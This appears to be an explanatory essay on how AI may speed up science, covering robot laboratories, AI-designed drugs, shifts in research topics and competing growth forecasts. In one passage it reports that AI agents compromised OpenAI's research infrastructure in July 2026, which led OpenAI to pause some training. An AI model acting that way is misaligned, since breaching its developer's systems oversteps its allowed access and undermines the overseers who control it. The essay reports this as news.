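In early 2026 OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks reported a much larger trial. They connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory and asked it to reduce the cost of making a protein using material from broken-open cells. The laboratory tested more than 36,000 recipes in six rounds, and the cost fell by about 40%, from $698 to $422 per gram. People still had to prepare and load the chemicals, and the companies tried the method on only one protein.

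Both projects suited robots unusually well. Each test used the same equipment, finished within hours or days and produced a single number. The Ginkgo laboratory could run thousands of tests at once, but it still needed several rounds because GPT-5 had to learn from the earlier results.

A third project shows what can go wrong when results are harder to interpret. In 2023 the A-Lab, a robot laboratory at Berkeley, reported making 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days. Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and their colleagues re-examined the measurements and concluded that it had discovered no new materials. The automated analysis had often misread X-ray patterns, and many of the reported materials were probably known compounds with their atoms arranged less neatly. Chemists had to spend time working out what the robots had made.

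### Drugs designed with AI

No drug that AI discovered or designed had full American approval as of October 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. The closest is zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis. Regulators expect to decide on it in early 2027. In two phase 3 trials, more than half of the patients taking it had almost clear skin after 16 weeks. It is debatable whether zasocitinib counts as an AI drug, since the company that discovered it relied on physics-based simulation as well as machine learning. It also blocks the same protein as an approved psoriasis drug. The software helped chemists design a better molecule, but they already knew that blocking this protein worked.

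Rentosertib, a drug for a fatal scarring of the lungs, is a clearer case. Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the drug's target and to design the molecule. In a phase 2 trial with 71 patients, the 18 who took the highest dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity over 12 weeks, while the 17 on a placebo lost an average of 20. The groups were so small that chance could explain much of the difference.

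Insilico took about 18 months to go from choosing a target to choosing a molecule, a step that often takes companies three years or more. It finished that step in early 2021 and treated the first patient in a phase 3 trial in September 2026, according to Insilico Medicine (2026). The step that AI sped up took about a fifth of the roughly seven years from the start of the project to that patient. Reducing it to zero would have brought the trial forward by only a year and a half.

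AI could still help a great deal if its drugs failed less often. In 2024 Madura Jayatunga and colleagues counted 24 drugs from AI companies that had completed phase 1, and 21 of them (88%) had succeeded, compared with about 70% of all drugs. If nothing else changed, this higher phase 1 success rate would produce only about a quarter more successful drugs. Of the ten that had completed phase 2, four had succeeded, about the same rate as other drugs. Bilodeau (2026), in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, also reports that the early advantage might not last.

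Predictive validity is a plausible explanation. Success in phase 1 depends largely on chemistry that AI can learn from existing data, while success in phase 2 depends on whether acting on the drug's target helps patients, and for many diseases the data to predict that do not exist. Verge Genomics tried to get around this problem by using AI to study tissue from patients instead of relying on animals, but its drug for the nerve disease ALS failed in an early trial. In 2025, Recursion dropped its most advanced drug, for a disease of blood vessels in the brain, after longer follow-up did not confirm the first signs of benefit.

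Ten completed phase 2 trials are too few to settle whether AI picks better targets. Most AI-developed drugs now in trials also come from models that are several years old, so the trials are weak evidence of what today's models can do. That delay is part of the problem, because researchers will not know until around 2030 how well the models of 2026 choose targets.

### What scientists choose to study

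When AI makes some topics easier, researchers may crowd into them. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 41 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, received nearly five times as many citations and became team leaders more than a year earlier. But papers that used AI covered about a 5% narrower range of topics, and papers that cited the same AI-assisted work were 22% less likely to engage with one another.

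AI works best where data are already plentiful, so it probably draws researchers towards established questions. A narrowing of 5% is small compared with a threefold rise in output, though much of that rise may reflect which scientists chose to use AI. The larger risk is that a field stops collecting new kinds of data because analysing existing data is more rewarding.

Individual papers that use AI look more novel. Bianchini, Geuna and Shermatov (2025), in *Scientific Discovery in the Age of AI and Supercomputing*, estimated how likely a paper is to introduce a term that later papers adopt. The chance was about 5% for papers that used neither AI nor a supercomputer, 7 to 8% for those that used one, and 16% for those that used both. They acknowledge that the best researchers may have adopted these tools first. This finding is compatible with the narrowing of topics, since many people can each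 add something new to the same few topics.

Outside mathematics and software, the volume of research shows little sign of a dramatic change so far. Brand (2026), in *Where is the acceleration of science?*, examined papers posted online before journal review. The number of papers grew fastest in AI, where abstracts also became more alike. Papers did not contain more theorems, tables or figures than before. Brand finished in June, before most of the large mathematical results, and a count of papers would not have measured their importance anyway.

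### What becomes scarce

DeBardeleben, a computer scientist at Los Alamos National Laboratory, asks what would limit science if AI did nearly all computer-based work better and more cheaply than people. He expects four things to become scarce: selection, physical access, validation and institutional choice. His example is a search for a material that can survive extreme conditions. AI agents propose 10,000 candidates, and simulations narrow them to 40. The programme can afford to make six, and only two fit the instrument's schedule.

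*Selection* means deciding which questions and candidates deserve attention. Mathematicians have begun to worry about this. Tao (2026), a leading mathematician, argues that good open problems may become scarce even though anyone can invent endless new ones, such as calculating a very distant digit of pi. Most of these invented problems would teach nobody anything. He compares this to a country that is short of drinking water but surrounded by ocean. If he is right, AI may use up fruitful problems faster than people can find new ones.

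*Physical access* means being able to use instruments, obtain samples and study patients. Robots ease shortages of access for standard tests, but they can't create a second Large Hadron Collider or speed up a clinical trial. DeBardeleben expects robot laboratories to help least in fields that depend on unique observations or large facilities.

*Validation* means establishing which claims the evidence supports. Monthly submissions of new papers in combinatorics, a branch of mathematics, roughly doubled between January and July 2026, so there are more papers to check. In the *Open Letter about the Mathathon*, a protest against an AI problem-solving event at the California Institute of Technology, mathematicians complain that they must verify, explain and sometimes discredit AI results without pay or credit.

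DeBardeleben argues that reasoning can't supply a measurement nobody has made. This is his reply to the objection that AI should make selection and validation easier too, because both involve reasoning. The reply is convincing for experimental science but less so for mathematics, where computers already check many of the proofs. Even in mathematics, people have to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended. Nobody had yet done so for OpenAI's October proofs when Leech and colleagues wrote, four days after the release.

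*Institutional choice* means deciding which aims and risks are acceptable, and who answers for the result. DeBardeleben thinks people and organisations must keep this role because an AI system can't be held accountable as they can. OpenAI faced such a choice in July 2026, when it discovered that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down a service used for training and, for two weeks, paused one kind of training on the models it meant to release. In August it further restricted work on its new Astra models because they might have dangerous hacking abilities. In the following week, the affected research used 59% less computing power on Astra, but OpenAI reports that researchers moved most of that computing power to other models, so the total hardly changed.

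## From more human experts to superhuman AI: estimates and disagreements

AI transformed parts of mathematics within a year, but clinical trials still take about as long as they did before. To forecast what better AI would do, people have to extend evidence about émigré chemists, crash programmes and gifted teenagers to something that isn't human. The fifth premise is that adding superhuman AI would be like adding very able people, but AI could be either less useful or more useful than they would be.

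### Where AI differs from human experts

Adding researchers has a different effect from speeding them up. If a field gets ten times as many mathematicians, progress rises less than tenfold because some of them will duplicate one another's work. If the existing mathematicians think ten times as fast, each can still read the others' results before choosing what to do next, so they make ten years' progress in a year. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) estimates that a year with a hundred times the research effort achieves roughly as much as a year of research running 30 times as fast. Evidence about the effect of adding researchers therefore understates what fast AI could do in subjects that need only thought. Most of this advantage disappears in a laboratory, because faster thinking doesn't make cells grow faster.

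AI systems that do research are also cheap to copy. Raising and educating a scientist takes about 25 years, but anyone with enough chips can quickly copy an AI system along with everything it has learned. *From AGI to ASI*, a report by Google DeepMind researchers (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), estimates that the computing cost of a fixed AI task will fall by a factor of at least four each year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $15,000 in eight years and less than $1,000 in ten. Because every copy is equally able, copying also avoids the decline in average ability that Ekerdt and Wu found as research expanded.

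Copies of an AI researcher still need chips, and so do AI research experiments. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* argues that an AI company should run no copies unless their ideas are better than those of the best human researchers, because computing power is scarcer than ideas. That claim was too strong, since by August 2026 OpenAI's agents were working more hours than its research staff, although people still did nearly all the high-level planning.

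AI also has the advantage of breadth, because one system can draw on the literature of every field. This should help most when a solution combines methods from distant fields, as some of the 2026 proofs did. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that a system could work on a single problem for the equivalent of thousands of lifetimes.

Copies of one model have the disadvantage of sharing blind spots. Suppose each researcher has a 5% chance of solving a problem. If 100 of them think independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is over 99%. If 100 copies of one model always succeed or fail together, the chance is still 5%. Real copies fall somewhere in between, because the same model can try different approaches on different runs. Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question whether near-identical models can benefit from working together the way a varied group of people does. Today's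 groups of AI agents mostly gain by splitting up the work. Genewein and colleagues also raise the possibility that systems trained on human concepts will struggle to form new ones from raw data, which would matter most in fields that need a new theory.

AI also has no body. A chemist who emigrated in 1933 could walk into a new laboratory, notice that a flask had turned the wrong colour and show a student what to do about it. AI needs sensors, robots or human assistants to do the same, although it can do a good deal of laboratory work with their help.

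Finally, AI lacks legal authority and public trust. It has no medical licence, nobody can sue it, and volunteers may not want it to run their trial. Some of this caution is reasonable. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that where mistakes endanger people, the use of AI lags decades behind its invention. One of their examples is a tool meant to warn American hospitals of sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. Outside researchers found that it missed two thirds of cases. Better AI could earn more trust, but it would need to build a record of good results, which takes time.

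The human evidence is therefore probably too pessimistic about mathematics and too optimistic about clinical trials.

### A million von Neumanns

*Genius on Demand* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025) retells a famous story about John von Neumann, who helped put quantum mechanics on a firm mathematical footing, co-founded game theory and influenced the design of the modern computer. In the story, he is asked a puzzle about two cyclists who start 20 miles apart and ride towards each other, each at 10 miles an hour, while a fly flies back and forth between their front wheels at 15 miles an hour. How far does the fly travel before they meet? The quick solution is to notice that the cyclists meet after an hour, so the fly covers 15 miles. Von Neumann answered instantly, and the disappointed questioner assumed he had heard the trick before, but he had added up the infinite series of ever-shorter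 flights.

People who expect very fast progress sometimes imagine a million copies of von Neumann running on computers. A common objection is that groups achieve more than individuals because their members specialise. Von Neumann knew a lot of mathematics but little biology, and a million people who all know the same things would be less useful than a good university.

The reply is that he could learn. If the copies wanted to build a chemical factory, one could spend a few months learning chemical engineering, another accounting and a third industrial automation. Once one copy had learned accounting, the others could duplicate that copy, so nobody would need to learn it again. Lack of specialised knowledge would therefore delay the group and add to its costs, but would not greatly limit what the group could eventually do.

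Specialised knowledge does not guarantee independent judgement, though. In 1932 von Neumann published what many physicists took as proof that no deeper theory could remove chance from quantum mechanics. Three years later the philosopher Grete Hermann pointed out that it relied on an unjustified assumption, but hardly anyone noticed until the physicist John Bell made a similar criticism in 1966. A million von Neumanns might all have made the same assumption, however much physics each had read. AI companies could reduce this risk by training models in different ways or telling some copies to criticise the others' work, but nobody knows how much variety that would produce.

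Even a varied group would need something to work on. Von Neumann's calculations for the plutonium bomb were useful because the Manhattan Project had built reactors to make plutonium.

### Which questions abundant genius should answer

*Genius on Demand* contains a simple model of where to send very able people when they are scarce, and what changes when AI makes them plentiful. Questions lie along a line, with one known answer in the middle. A routine worker guesses from the known answer, and the guess gets less reliable as the distance d from it grows. A genius works out the exact answer from first principles, but the effort rises with the square of the distance:

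value of a routine worker's answer = 1 − d/q

value of a genius's answer = 1 − η × d²

Here q is how far existing knowledge reaches. A routine worker does better not to answer questions beyond that point. The constant η (eta) measures how difficult original work is. The table uses q = 0.25 and sets η at 2 for human geniuses and 3 for AI, which makes the AI somewhat less efficient.

| Distance from what is known | Routine worker | Human genius | AI genius |
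|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.995 | 0.993 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.875 | 0.81 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

A human genius adds only about 0.2 to what a routine worker would achieve on problems close to existing knowledge, and 0.5 on problems furthest from it. The gain is largest, at 0.875, at the point where ordinary methods stop working, so a manager should assign scarce geniuses there first.

With unlimited AI geniuses, every question gets an answer. In this example, AI eventually replaces all the routine workers, and human geniuses move to the most distant questions, where their lead over AI is greatest.

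This supports Amodei's claim in one respect. Many answerable questions go unstudied because the people who could answer them are busy with better ones. The purpose of the DNA repeats that led to CRISPR was one such question for years. OpenAI's attempt on about 4,000 mathematical problems at once is an early example of what people can do when they no longer have to choose so carefully which questions to work on.

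The model is less useful for superhuman AI than the paper's title suggests. Agrawal and colleagues assume that AI is never more efficient than a human genius. In their equations, a more efficient AI would do at least as well as human geniuses on every question. They also assume that people use each new answer only once. In real research, an answer adds to what is known, which brings distant questions closer to existing knowledge. And the model counts only the effort of thinking, so we can learn little from it about biologists whose questions need experiments.

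### Fifty to a hundred years of biology in five to ten

In its reply to Amodei, Asimov Press quotes his "basic prediction" that AI will compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. That could mean a speed-up of 5 to 20 times. The prediction assumes that talent limits the rate of major discoveries and that researchers can pursue most of them at the same time. Amodei thinks a century of progress in one year is very unlikely, because researchers must repeat some experiments a certain number of times to learn things they can't deduce, and each repetition takes time.

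In that forecast, the 5 to 10 years begin when powerful AI exists. Amodei (2026) instead counts from the present in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that AI could cure most major diseases "in the next 5–10 years". That timetable is demanding, because a drug that spends the usual ten years in trials and review would have to reach its first patient in 2026 to be ready by 2036. A drug that moved as fast as imatinib, an unusually effective leukaemia drug, could start trials in 2033, but researchers would need drugs of that quality for most major diseases.

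The same essay argues that companies must slow the improvement of AI so that work on its risks can keep up. Amodei still expects progress to feel fast. But if companies and governments take this advice, the slower improvement of AI could delay the cures, separately from any limits set by biology.

### A century of technology in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse make a broader forecast and show their calculation. They use the idea production equation with λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4. If research effort grows by 4% a year, close to its average since 1930, technology improves by

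0.75 × 4% / 2.4 = 1.25% a year

and so becomes about 3.5 times as productive in a century. To get there in a decade, research effort has to rise in two ways:

1. It jumps by a factor of 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5, which makes progress ten times as fast immediately.
2. It then grows by 40% a year instead of 4%, because ideas get harder to find ten times as quickly. Over ten years this multiplies it by about 29.

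The two factors together come to about 620. If effort grew steadily with no jump at the start, it would have to rise about 2,600-fold under their equation to make up for the slow early years. MacAskill and Moorhouse use a round figure of 1,000, then multiply it by ten, to 10,000-fold, to allow for experiments and equipment that AI cannot speed up so easily.

They expect far more research effort than that. When they wrote, better software and more chips were increasing the number of AI workers the world could run about 25-fold a year. In their cautious scenario, growth slows to fivefold a year once AI matches the whole human research workforce. Research effort would still grow about ten-million-fold in a decade, a thousand times the increase they think necessary. One passage gives the cautious figure as ten billion, but the argument works with the smaller number. They conclude that a century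 of technological progress in a decade is more likely than not.

The tenfold allowance is the weakest step. It is a guess, and it assumes that enough extra thinking can always make up for a shortage of experiments. But in Benjamin Jones's model, no amount of thinking produces a tenfold speed-up if AI leaves too much of the work to people and equipment.

MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a milder version of this problem in a footnote. Suppose researchers first do the work that they can easily share out, and extra researchers increasingly have to wait for experiments that must happen in order. Progress might then follow a logarithm:

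growth rate = c × ln(research effort)

Under this equation, each doubling of effort adds the same amount to the growth rate, however fast progress already is. Ten million times the effort then speeds up progress about 13-fold, and they concede that their case "no longer seems clear", especially if ideas also get harder to find. The 10,000-fold increase that they treat as sufficient gives only about an eightfold speedup, and a tenfold speedup takes an increase of about 160,000-fold. The two equations fit today's research equally well because they differ greatly only after increases in effort that nobody has ever seen.

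They give several reasons why experiments might hold progress back less than this. With thinking so abundant, it would be worth devoting the equivalent of millions of years of human work to designing the most useful experiment possible. Researchers could also reuse old data, replace some experiments with simulations and invest heavily in new laboratories. These are good reasons to expect more from each experiment, but researchers running even a perfectly designed Alzheimer's trial would still have to wait for patients to decline.

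They also point out that the overall pace is an average across fields. Even if medicine and particle physics did not advance, enough progress in mathematics, computer science and fields that rely on simulation could add up to a century's worth. This argument defends their forecast but not Amodei's, which is about biology.

### Slower forecasts

Cowen's guess of half a percentage point of extra growth a year is the lowest of these forecasts. In his reply to Amodei on Marginal Revolution, he agrees with much of the essay but sees "human imperfections, and current institutional and legal constraints" as more binding. Inference Magazine expects AI to add 3 to 9 percentage points a year in the near future, probably towards the lower end. It assumes that most people will manage teams of AI agents rather than lose their jobs, and that how fast laboratories can run experiments will limit research.

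To compare these forecasts roughly, suppose the economy would otherwise grow by 2% a year. After ten years, Cowen's extra half point would make it 5% larger than it would have been, an extra 3 points would make it about a third larger, and an extra 9 points would make it 2.3 times as large. MacAskill and Moorhouse's century of progress in a decade would make productivity about three times as high as it would have been, and output would probably rise further as businesses invested in the new technology.

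Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, give no figure. They expect AI to transform society and to keep improving quickly, but think the speed of human and organisational change will limit its effects more than AI's abilities will. In medicine, for example, some people expect superintelligence to cure nearly every disease rapidly, and others reply that clinical trials take years. Kapoor and his co-authors think the useful question is how to test drugs faster, for instance by doing more testing in computer simulations.

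Kapoor and colleagues class Amodei's forecast with a view that often ignores such bottlenecks. This is somewhat unfair, because he rules out a century of biological progress in one year partly on account of them. Amodei (2026), in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, also complains that Congress can take several years to act, long enough for AI to go from an amusing toy to a country of geniuses. He disagrees with Kapoor and colleagues mainly about how much medical progress can go ahead while institutions catch up.

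MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that people will not speed up along with technology. They compare a tenfold acceleration to living through the last century while awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. Some schedules are hard to shorten even in an emergency. In late 2020, the American drug regulator's advisers did not meet to consider the Pfizer vaccine until almost a month after the company announced its trial results. One possible reason is a rule that requires 15 days' notice of such meetings.

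| Forecast | When it starts | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei: 50–100 years of biology in 5–10 | When powerful AI exists | Talent limits discovery, and many projects can run side by side |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse: a century of technology in 10 years | When AI matches human research effort | Extra thinking can make up for scarce experiments |
| Inference Magazine: 3–9 points of extra growth a year | The near future | Experiments limit research, and people still manage AI |
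| Cowen: half a point of extra growth a year | Gradually, over decades | People and institutions adapt slowly |
| Kapoor and colleagues: no figure | No date | Organisations set the pace |

### How hard are the technologies?

Most of these forecasts focus more on AI than on the technologies it is supposed to invent. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) argues that forecasters have thought hard about how good AI will be but neglected how hard particular technologies are to develop. It quotes the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, who expects a fast-growing population of superhuman AI agents to develop technologies like near-light-speed spacecraft within a year or two. Whether that is plausible depends a good deal on how hard such spacecraft are to build.

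Epoch AI proposes that some researchers define one technology precisely, state their assumptions about AI and then estimate how long the work would take. The evidence on Alzheimer's disease shows how this might go, though the numbers here are only illustrative:

1. The goal is a drug that halves the rate of decline in early Alzheimer's, with one successful large trial to prove it.
2. AI designs new drugs instantly and robots make them overnight, but patients decline at their usual pace.
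3. Each attempt takes about a year for safety and dose testing, half a year to recruit patients and 18 months to follow them, or three years in all.

The project takes three years if the first drug works, and twelve if researchers must learn from three failures before the fourth succeeds. Testing several drugs at once helps only if the right one is among them. A more intelligent AI would therefore speed up this project mostly by reducing the number of attempts, which would require better ways to predict which drugs work in people.

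Epoch AI argues that a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do is useful even if nobody can predict what it would think of. If a billion AI systems as good as top human experts could build something within a few years, a billion smarter ones could too. If the expert-level systems probably could not, people at least know which further ability they are arguing about.

This kind of study has sometimes worked. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before any rocket reached space. Epoch AI admits that it chose successful examples. Also, Tsiolkovsky showed only that space travel was possible, not when it would happen, and AI forecasts need a date.

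### Facts, dates and definitions

Some of the disagreement is about facts that can be checked. The most important is how far extra thinking can replace experiments. The success rate of AI-designed drugs in phase 2 trials will provide evidence on this. Another is whether AI can do open-ended research as well as it solves problems with checkable answers. Kapoor and colleagues report that in a first test of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers that leading AI agents wrote. The team plans to repeat the test as models improve, so the result may soon change.

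Other disagreements are about dates. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), Dwarkesh Patel expected AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away, but changed this view largely because AI had advanced so quickly in mathematics. In a debate Patel published two weeks later, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation and about a 20% chance that self-improving AI would surpass every human expert before 2029.

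Someone who accepts Patel's date for powerful AI and someone who accepts Erdil's could agree about what happens afterwards. If Amodei is right that 5 to 10 years of powerful AI would be enough for a century of progress in biology, the first would expect that progress between 2035 and 2040, and the second between 2045 and 2050. In 2036 they would therefore still disagree about whether the forecast had failed.

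People also mean different things by progress. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis was a historic discovery, but it has so far added almost nothing to economic output. Epoch AI notes that the measured growth rate could fall during what anyone would recognise as explosive growth. Statisticians weight goods by their prices, so producing far more of something that has become nearly free adds little to the total.

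Amodei and Cowen could both be right about their main figures. Discoveries in biology might come ten times as fast while slow hospitals, schools and planning offices kept the extra economic growth to half a percentage point a year. They disagree more directly about how long patients will wait for a good new drug, which is about ten years in Cowen's example and about one year in Amodei's forecast.
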